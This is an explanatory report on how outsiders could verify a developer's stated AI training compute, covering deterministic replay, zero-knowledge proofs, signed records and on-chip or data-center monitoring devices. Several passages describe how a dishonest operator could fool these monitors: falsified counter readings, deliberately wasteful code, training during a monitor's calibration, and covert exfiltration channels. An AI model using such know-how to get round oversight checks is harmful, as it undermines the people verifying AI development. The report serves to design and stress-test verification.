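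Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A chip adds millions of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. Different chips also divide the work differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) attributes this to the number and size of their computing units and to their caches, the small memories that hold data close to those units. Settings that make results repeatable on one type of chip don't make an H100's results match those of an older V100. The differences in results grow over a long run, and two models can end up about equally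 accurate but give quite different answers.

A verifier can accept small differences between the original run and the replay, as the early schemes did, but a dishonest developer could exploit that tolerance. Requiring identical numbers would prevent this, but it slows training, mostly in attention, where software has to add up contributions from many parts of a text in a fixed order. FlashAttention, a widely used program for this step, has a repeatable mode. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that this mode makes the backward pass through attention take 24% longer in version 3 of FlashAttention and 19% longer in version 4.

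Newer software has greatly reduced the slowdown from making training repeatable. *DASH* (2026) speeds up the repeatable backward pass through attention by up to 1.28 times by scheduling the work better. With *FoldAttention*, the time for a whole training step of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was within 0.5% of the time with ordinary software, and three runs of 2,000 updates ended with identical weights. *DASH* also describes repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry because it helps engineers find out why a run went wrong. If so, some developers already accept the slowdown to make debugging easier.

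Replaying a run on a different type of chip is harder. *Verde* (2025) presents a software library that rewrites common operations so that every chip adds numbers in the same order. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead simulates the developer's chip on an ordinary processor, without changing the developer's software. It reproduced every bit of several Nvidia chips' results when multiplying 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The verifier needs to know which chip the developer used but doesn't need to own one. An ordinary processor is far too slow to repeat a large run, so this method suits spot checks.

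### Newer replay schemes

In *OVIG* (2026), the developer commits to the weights at regular intervals, and verifiers replay a random selection of the intervals. The paper tested this by fine-tuning 24.9 million parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model. For a run of a million updates, it recommends intervals of 2,000 updates and replaying 25 or 50 of the 500 intervals (5% or 10%). If a developer had hidden extra training in a tenth of the intervals, 25 random replays would miss all of it about 7% of the time, and 50 would miss all of it about 0.5% of the time. But replaying 5% of a run takes at least 5% of its compute, compared with 1.3% for the memorization test.

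*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records a fingerprint of the weights after every update, so the developer can save complete copies less often. The software multiplies each table of weights by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the result. An undeclared change that keeps the fingerprint the same has to alter many weights, which makes replay more likely to expose it. Liu and Sharma tested the software on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory.

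The developer bears this overhead, while the verifier bears the 1.3%, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Liu and Sharma designed their system mainly to make research papers trustworthy, and the practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with scrambled software running alongside the training. That may be reasonable for a university group, but a frontier laboratory with billions of dollars at stake could put far more effort into breaking the software.

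Replay also has to protect trade secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests sending the transcript to a data center that both sides trust, where partial re-running could verify practically every property of the declared run. Snapshots of the weights taken by the chips could help show that the transcript describes what the hardware ran. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the verifier holds only signed hashes of the developer's records until it challenges a random sample. The developer then enters the records for that sample into a sealed environment that can output only an answer in an agreed format. The related *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively prefers this approach, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second option "if and when they mature".

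### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard example, a woman wants to prove to a color-blind friend that two balls have different colors. The friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he is convinced that the colors differ but still doesn't know which ball is which color.

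*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that software first rewrites every operation in a computation as equations between whole numbers. The developer commits to all the numbers, and a program produces a short proof that the numbers satisfy the equations. The verifier can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights or the data.

A proof of training takes far longer to produce than to check. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop checked the proof of one update in under 8 milliseconds, but producing it took 17 to 31 seconds, even though the update changed only a small set of added parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports 122 to 249 seconds per update for similar fine-tuning of models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the update itself. At that ratio, proving the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which took Meta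 30.84 million chip-hours, would take about 31 billion chip-hours.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by proving the finished model's loss. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. Because the proof covers only the finished model, the work required doesn't depend on the length of the training run, but the proof also contains no information about how much compute the run used.

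### A proposal for frontier pre-training

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that cryptographic proofs could cover a large pre-training run with acceptable overhead. An earlier estimate had put the overhead at about 500,000 times the computation needed for training. Their design reduces it by letting the chips train almost as usual and proving only small, randomly chosen pieces. The proofs also reproduce the chips' actual rounding, whereas earlier systems proved a whole-number version of the computation instead of the one the chips ran.

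Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that commits it to the dataset, the initial weights and a private specification of the model and training procedure. To produce this hash, software hashes small pieces of the data, then hashes those hashes together in pairs until one is left. The resulting tree of hashes lets the developer later prove that a piece belongs to the dataset without showing the rest. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every update, and the developer publishes these hashes in a chain so that it can't change them afterwards.

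A developer could still invent a consistent set of records for training that never happened. The auditor therefore installs taps on the cables between servers and hashes the traffic independently. To challenge the developer, the auditor picks an update and some random entries in its intermediate results. The developer loads the saved weights, repeats that part of the training and feeds the numbers to the proof software. The software checks them against the published hashes and, if they crossed a cable, against the tap's record. With 4,605 random entries, the chance of missing a change that affects at least 1% of the numbers is about 10^−20.

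The design has three kinds of proof:

| Proof | When | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis proof | Once, at the start | One full update, on data the auditor picked at random, follows the committed specification |
| Step proof | Many times during or after the run | The sampled numbers in an update follow from the committed weights and data |
| Ex-ante attestation | Throughout the run | The run stays within limits declared beforehand, such as a maximum total FLOP |

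The ex-ante attestation would enforce a compute threshold. The proof for each training step adds that update's operations to a running total and fails if the total exceeds the declared limit.

A developer that wanted to understate its compute would have to hide a larger model, more updates or more data. A larger model would have weight tables of the wrong shape or produce results that don't fit the declared layers, and extra updates would raise the number of exchanges between servers that the taps count. Extra data is harder to detect. If the developer used α times as much data as it declared, a random check of one update's input would miss the lie with probability 1/α, so Q checks would catch it with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Seven checks give a 99% chance of catching a developer that used twice the declared data. The same chance of detection would take 49 checks for 10% extra data and 156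 for 3%, which is the gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training estimate and the European threshold.

The estimated overhead, for a run like Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million, is about 2–10%:

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Target for optimized software; a simpler version adds 1.6–3.3% |
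| Producing the proofs | 0.33% | Calculated |
| Storing weights from the last 100 updates | Below 0.1% | Calculated |

The overhead of repeatability rose from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for texts of 8,192, so it could be higher for longer texts. The measurements also don't cover a common way of splitting each layer's work among the chips within a server. The available settings for making this method repeatable reduce communication speed by at least 64%, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom software to solve the problem.

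The proofs are cheap only because of sampling. Proving one complete update would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 updates in the example run would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. Sampling can easily miss a single altered update, but this matters less for compute claims than for other claims, because a developer would have to alter many updates to hide a lot of compute.

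Most of the system has not been built, so "possible" in the paper's title is a forecast. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips actually use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their highest-risk milestone and say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol. Nobody has settled how to match the bytes on the cables to the numbers in the training software, either. An honest run of this size might also contain 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, each of which looks the same as tampering. The researchers list these among 13 open problems and estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away.

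The base design also covers only models trained at a single site, and only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It couldn't yet verify DeepSeek-V4-Pro or LongCat-2.0, the two models closest to the European threshold, because both are mixture-of-experts models. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning either.

### Signed training records

A developer could sign its training records with existing cryptography. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes attaching signed statements to a model that describe its data, code, software environment, random seeds, type of chip, and start and end times. The signature also covers a hash of the model file, so nobody can move the statements to a different model. The proposal is meant to protect companies from downloading tampered model files. The short position paper outlines experiments but reports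 no results.

A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. If a developer trained on 40 trillion tokens and signed a record that gave 33 trillion, the signature would still be valid. The proposed record also omits the number of chips, so even an accurate one wouldn't be enough for a hardware-based estimate.

Signing is still useful because it stops a developer from quietly revising its account. If DeepSeek had signed and timestamped R1's chip-hours when it released the model, instead of publishing them eight months later, readers would know that it hadn't adjusted the number during the controversy over its costs. If an employee later leaked the real logs, a signed false statement would also be good evidence against the developer. But Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on how many developers adopt it.

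### Work outside the declared run

Replay and cryptographic proofs can show that a declared run took place, but not that the developer ran nothing else. Ruling out other runs still requires accounting for compute across all the developer's chips. A proof can also miss some of the compute used for a single model. A training transcript starts with a finished dataset, so it leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic text. Under the European Commission's definition, the invented run used 11.06 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. A flawless proof of its pre-training would confirm only 7.20 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

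## Measuring compute with devices on or around the chips

To rule out undeclared work, a verifier needs evidence of what every chip was doing, preferably from a device the developer can't tamper with. Researchers have proposed placing such devices inside the chip, next to it, or on the data center's cables. Most proposals are meant for international agreements between rival governments with skilled hackers. A regulator checking one company's compute figure could accept weaker guarantees.

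### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) occasionally save a copy of whatever part of a model's weights is in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a training transcript for each model. Inspectors would choose chips at random, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that explains each saved copy. The inspectors and the developer would then check, with a method like proof-of-learning, that the declared training would have led to those weights. A copy that no transcript explains would point to an undeclared run.

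The compute figure comes from the transcripts, and the snapshots show whether a transcript is missing. Inspectors need to sample only a small share of the chips. A hidden run would need about 1,760 H100s, running at 74% of their 16-bit peak, to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If it used that many of the hypothetical laboratory's 30,000 chips, and each saved at least one snapshot, inspecting 50 random chips would expose it 95% of the time. At a company with a million H100s, where compute accounting is much harder, inspectors would have to examine about 1,700 chips for the same odds.

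Inspectors have to trust that the firmware is genuine, which the chip's security features are supposed to prove. They also have to know about every chip, so Shavit proposes that the countries that produce AI chips track them through the supply chain. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, also describes in-person inspection, a low-tech method.

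Older chips are a gap in either case. By 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of them, many without the necessary security features, and Shavit warns that governments may be unable to upgrade or even find them. The system can therefore reliably detect only training runs too large for those chips to carry out together. Shavit describes the proposal as a high-level design and lists problems still to solve.

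### A sealed processor for each chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes locking each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which would sign statements about them. Processors on thousands of chips could combine their records and attest that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number. They could also attest that no model trained on those chips had ever exceeded a limit. Tampering with an enclosure would erase the signing key.

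A count taken at the chip would include recomputation and failed runs, which the published definitions exclude. The count could still support a claim to be below a limit, because the extra operations only raise it. But to confirm an exact figure, the verifier would also need to know what each operation was for.

Everyone involved would have to trust the design and manufacture of the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the design to be open source and the supply chain monitored to the satisfaction of all sides. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. The closest existing technology is confidential computing, in which chips encrypt the data they work on and can prove some facts about it. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the versions for AI chips did not yet work across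 several chips at once, which they would need to do for any large training run.

### Counters that chips already have

AI chips already record their own power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data transfers, and reading these counters doesn't slow the chip down. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took one reading per second from Nvidia chips and trained a classifier to recognize training. It was right 98.2% of the time across different types of hardware when the operator wasn't trying to disguise the work. Hausenloy and Li used Anthropic's Claude to judge from similar readings whether a job was training and how large a model it involved.

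Neither method measures FLOP. Counters of matrix-unit activity come closer, since Pedersen and colleagues used them to estimate utilization. But all of these readings reach the verifier through software that the operator controls, so the operator could alter them or send readings recorded on an earlier day. Preventing that would require a protected channel from the counter to the verifier, which existing chips don't provide.

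Counters could still soon help researchers develop better methods. Researchers need readings from large runs, with reliable labels of what the chips were doing. Frontier companies are unlikely to supply the labels, but publicly funded centers could. For example, Switzerland's Alps cluster has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, and its operators use it to develop Apertus, a model whose weights and training data are public. Readings from such a run would reveal few secrets, but researchers couldn't learn from them how a dishonest operator behaves.

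### Power sensors and the utilization problem

A sensor outside the chip does not rely on the operator's software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mainly from the research organization RAND, treats such sensors as one of three technical approaches, alongside security features in the chips and taps on the network. The verifier would replay samples of the declared work on a small trusted cluster to confirm that it was real, then compare the declared total with an estimate from power meters or other sensors.

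This comparison depends on how much work the chips could have done, which is hard to establish for training. The hypothetical laboratory's run took 32.4 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. To be sure of catching hidden work, the verifier should assume that the chips could have reached a high utilization, but it might then accuse an honest laboratory whose declared run really needed all those hours. Avoiding that mistake requires the contradictory assumption that the same chips could only have reached a low utilization in those hours.

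The next table shows the effect of three assumptions. The last column is for a dishonest laboratory whose chips could have reached 60% and which used the spare capacity for a hidden run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Utilization the verifier assumes was possible | Hidden work that would fit | If the laboratory is honest | If it hid a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP | It remains under suspicion | The estimate is large enough to cover the run |
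| 50% | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | It remains under suspicion | The estimate covers about half of the run |
| 40% | None | The verifier clears it | The verifier clears it |

Under every assumption except the last, a training run could still exceed the European threshold, and the last lets a dishonest lab set its own allowance. No general rule is likely to give the right figure, because utilization in recent runs has ranged from below 8% to 45%.

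Power readings can help reveal hidden work, because chips draw less power while waiting. If the verifier could predict the power pattern of the declared job, hidden work in the pauses would show up as extra consumption. Baker and colleagues list this prediction as an unsolved problem, which involves working out the best utilization a given job can achieve on a given cluster and the power it would draw. A developer might also write deliberately wasteful code to make its declared job appear to need more time. Baker and colleagues call for tests that can recognize code designed to fool a partial replay.

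Kimpson has tested sensors for a narrower purpose, catching training during hours that an operator declares as something else. The test recorded 23.4 hours of a chip's supply current with a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that senses the current in a cable without touching the conductor. The software learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or answering queries, then flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of training.

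The software flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five different ways. When the operator alternated training with declared queries, the software detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. Because it treats all training as forbidden, it couldn't show that a declared training run was larger than stated. It could check for hidden training in the hours that the hypothetical laboratory declared as idle or used for customers, which make up 14.5 million of the 64.8 million available.

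False alarms would be a serious problem at that scale. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and at that rate 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 an hour. One alarm is too few to establish the rate, but even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, someone would have to investigate 34 false alarms an hour.

The verifier also has to supervise the recording that the monitor learns from. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm during nearly all idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm.

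### Network taps

A network tap copies the data that chips send each other. A tap on the right cables could count a training run's updates and give some indication of the model's size, but it wouldn't directly show how many tokens went into each update. The tap is more useful for checking a training record, because the traffic has to match what the declared run would have sent.

Baker and colleagues propose tapping the chips' traffic with devices that both sides have vetted and analyzing it on small clusters that both can guard. Some taps could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. They count the sealed guarantee processor among these devices because it also intercepts everything a chip sends and receives. Nobody has yet shown how to prove from intercepted traffic that a cluster ran the declared job and nothing else. Tapping links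 this fast may also require new device designs.

### A system for a whole data center

The most detailed plan for equipping existing data centers comes from MIRI. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a June 2026 working draft, Naci Cankaya sets out how two hostile governments could monitor each other's AI work without trusting each other's chips. Under the plan's design requirements, the equipment would have to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and governments would have to be able to install it in weeks or months.

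Cankaya's draft assumes that nobody can prove a complex chip is free of sabotage. Researchers have built a malicious circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. For three decades, nuclear arms inspectors have sought electronics that both sides could trust, and they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft therefore limits shared trust to parts that an inspector can understand by looking at them, such as a splitter made of two fused strands of glass fiber.

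The taps would go on the links that connect a group of AI chips to the outside. Each tap hashes the passing traffic and sends out only the hashes. A splitter gives the developer the same signal the verifier receives, so the developer can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap is leaking nothing else. The developer stores the original traffic for later random challenges, and at least three computers in a sealed room check each challenged piece. The developer, the verifier and a third party each trust a different one of these computers, and no result leaves the room unless their results all match.

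The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data center. If a verifier checks 3,000 random records and finds none that are false, it can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of all the records are false.

A hidden model would be of little use if nothing could leave the building. Cankaya suggests limiting secret channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power lines, to less than about a kilobit per second. At that speed, sending out a model with 300 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers would take about 150 years. Text is much smaller, so the model could still send out answers at up to about 60 tokens a second. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, uses a similar idea. The better a permitted computation predicts the data center's output, the less information that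 output can carry from a forbidden one.

However, the output limit isn't enough to verify a training-compute claim. A developer could train on more tokens than it declares and export the resulting weights openly as the released model, so the verifier would still have to replay parts of the run.

Cankaya also describes an optional memory test. The verifier fills a machine's spare memory with random data and then requests unpredictable pieces of it. If the developer has secretly erased some of the data to make room for another model, the machine has to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, which takes longer. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while a request to another server takes one or two. Filling the working memory of a whole group of chips would interrupt them for tens of minutes, and filling the slower storage drives would take hours.

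The system suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve customers as a self-contained group, with only text and other modest traffic crossing the boundary. In a large training run, either the boundary has to enclose the whole cluster or the taps have to handle the enormous traffic between chips. Cankaya thinks the second option would probably require randomly sampling the light in the fibers, and nobody yet knows whether existing optical links can spare enough light. Training across several data centers is even harder to verify. The verifier would have to treat each site separately and sample the links between sites, without the developer being able to predict which link it will sample or when.

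The draft leaves compute accounting to later versions. It suggests comparing the work that replay confirms with a simulation of what the hardware could have done, but other researchers' studies of this were still unpublished. The utilization problem would apply to this comparison too.

Cankaya doubts that verifying total FLOP would be sufficient for an international agreement. A total doesn't show whether a developer used an approved model, what people used it for, or whether humans can still follow its reasoning. In the draft, Cankaya therefore aims to capture evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. Baker and colleagues make the related point that someone still has to establish whether a limit on operations reduces the intended risk. Both are objections to compute limits as policy. Someone who only wants to check whether training a model took 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP has less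 need for a record of every answer it gave.

Readers of the draft also objected that it requires too much too soon. One suggested starting with the coarse signals that cloud providers already collect, and sending inspectors whenever a job looks as if it might be training. This would be far cheaper, and the signals wouldn't need to be conclusive on their own, but it would provide a much weaker check on a stated compute figure.

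### What researchers have built

By late 2026, researchers had built and tested several of the components, but the complete systems existed only on paper.

| Component | State |
|---|---|
| Activity counters | In ordinary use, without protection against a dishonest operator |
| Current sensor that detects training | Tested on 23.4 hours of recordings |
| Network taps for ordinary traffic | In commercial use, including 60 devices at the Frankfurt stock exchange |
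| Filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic | Built on a programmable switch; the tamper-resistant version that a treaty would probably need does not exist |
| Tests that fill and challenge memory | Early experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design |
| Telling one server's memory from another's by response time | Not demonstrated, as far as Cankaya knows |
| Weight snapshots, guarantee processors, sealed checking rooms | Designs |

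The commercial taps show that copying traffic at scale is practical, but not that the equipment would withstand a government trying to defeat it. Stock exchanges and telephone companies install taps on their own networks, so they have no reason to sabotage them.

Public and philanthropic organizations have supported much of this work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the reports on guarantee processors, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, initiated a workshop to plan verification for future agreements. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, the attendees included Petrie, Kulp and Cankaya, who contributed to three of the main proposals. The field has since grown. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about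 AI systems, including from sensors. Baker and colleagues, however, had earlier listed funding, pilot programs and attempts to break the proposed systems among the things the field lacked.

Much recent work concerns inference, the use of finished models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular response. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that this approach is attractive because a verifier who can establish that chips only run approved models can enforce a complete pause on training. Checking that a training run stays below a FLOP limit is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Lui warns against putting most of the field's resources into the easier problem. The shift toward inference is a setback for anyone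 who wants to verify a training-compute figure, though tools that confirm which chips were serving customers would help to account for the other chips.

Estimates of when such systems could be ready are rough. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, concludes that verifying rules for data centers appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Its example needs special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides have verified. David (in Somerville) wrote in December, in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), that the tools were not ready to deploy. The author is not an expert and relied heavily on AI for the research, but the state of the components supports that conclusion.

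The next table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Intrusiveness | New chips? | Protection of secrets | Time to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Firmware on every chip, stored transcripts, inspections | Only where chips lack the security features | Inspectors work from hashes and a joint check | Depends on replacing or tracking older chips |
| Guarantee processor | Sees everything entering and leaving the chip, and can block it | Yes, or at least new enclosures | Encrypts data and releases only agreed statements | Years |
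| Existing counters | Low | No | Weights and data stay private | Now, if the verifier trusts the operator |
| Power and current sensors | Sensors on supply cables | No | Readings might reveal some of the model's design | Unclear; tested only on a small scale |
| Network taps | Copies of traffic between chips | Not for the simplest versions | Depends on a trusted place to analyze the copies | Unclear; analysis methods are unsolved |
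| MIRI's system | Taps, guards, shielding and a sealed room | No | Only hashes and agreed results leave | Weeks or months is the goal, once the parts exist |

Devices that require less from the developer provide weaker evidence if the developer is dishonest. Counters are available today but are easy to falsify. The guarantee processor could in principle attest to a FLOP total directly, but it is among the devices furthest from use.

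### Are the devices premature or dangerous?

A device that can observe a training run is an obvious target for spies, since a compromised tap would expose weights, training data and customers' conversations. In the MIRI draft's design, a tap can send out only hashes that the developer has checked, and the developer's own equipment retransmits the signal so that no message can be hidden in its timing or light. A malicious device in the sealed room could still leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a fault, so the two sides would have to agree how many faults to tolerate. Cankaya accepts that even a few bits leaked from the room could matter.

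Devices that can stop a chip create a different danger. Under one option, a guarantee processor would block its chip unless it installed a firmware update about every three months, so whoever controlled the updates could shut down a country's AI industry by withholding one. Petrie and colleagues would let the parties choose who sets the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest that several parties should have to approve its use. A regulator can avoid the problem by using devices that only measure.

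A stronger objection is that the technology is premature. Baker and colleagues themselves expect that opponents could get around the on-chip and off-chip devices until research makes substantial progress, so a government that relied on them now might be overconfident. The usual reply is that the research has to begin before anyone needs the results. David (in Somerville) argues that without these tools, an agreement to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites, whereas the tools could allow the data centers to reopen.

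Supporters also argue that the devices don't need to be perfect, because a country that wants to appear compliant has to escape detection every time it cheats. This works only if an alarm is good evidence of cheating. With thousands of false alarms an hour, investigators would soon learn to ignore them, and a cheater could go unnoticed. Reducing false alarms may therefore deter cheating more than raising a detection rate that is already 99.9%.

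The devices can measure only the chips they are attached to. Strict monitoring could lead developers to move sensitive work to data centers the verifier doesn't know about, especially if repeatable training or frequent memory tests made the monitored chips less productive. Cankaya treats the search for hidden sites as a mainly political problem outside the draft's scope. That omission may be tolerable if a developer's claim is about one named model on known chips, but the verifier would also need the chip tracking that Shavit proposed to check a claim that no larger model exists.
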